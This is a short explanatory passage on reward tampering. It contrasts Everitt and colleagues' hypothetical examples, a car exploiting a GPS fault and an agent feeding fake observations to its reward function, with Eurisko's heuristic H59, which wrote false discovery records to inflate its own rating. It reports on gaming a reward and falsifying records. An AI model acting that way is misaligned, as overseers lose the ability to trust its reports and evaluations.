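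H59 comes much closer to the warning about tampering. Everitt and colleagues wrote that reinforcement-learning agents at the time mostly could not seriously tamper with their rewards, and expected the problem to become more common as agents improved. Their examples of AI systems that tamper with inputs were all hypothetical, including a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived, and an agent that feeds its reward function fake observations of diamonds.

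H59 did something very like this in the early 1980s, when it gave a rating process false records of discoveries. This took hardly any ability, because Eurisko let all heuristics write in the records that determined their ratings.
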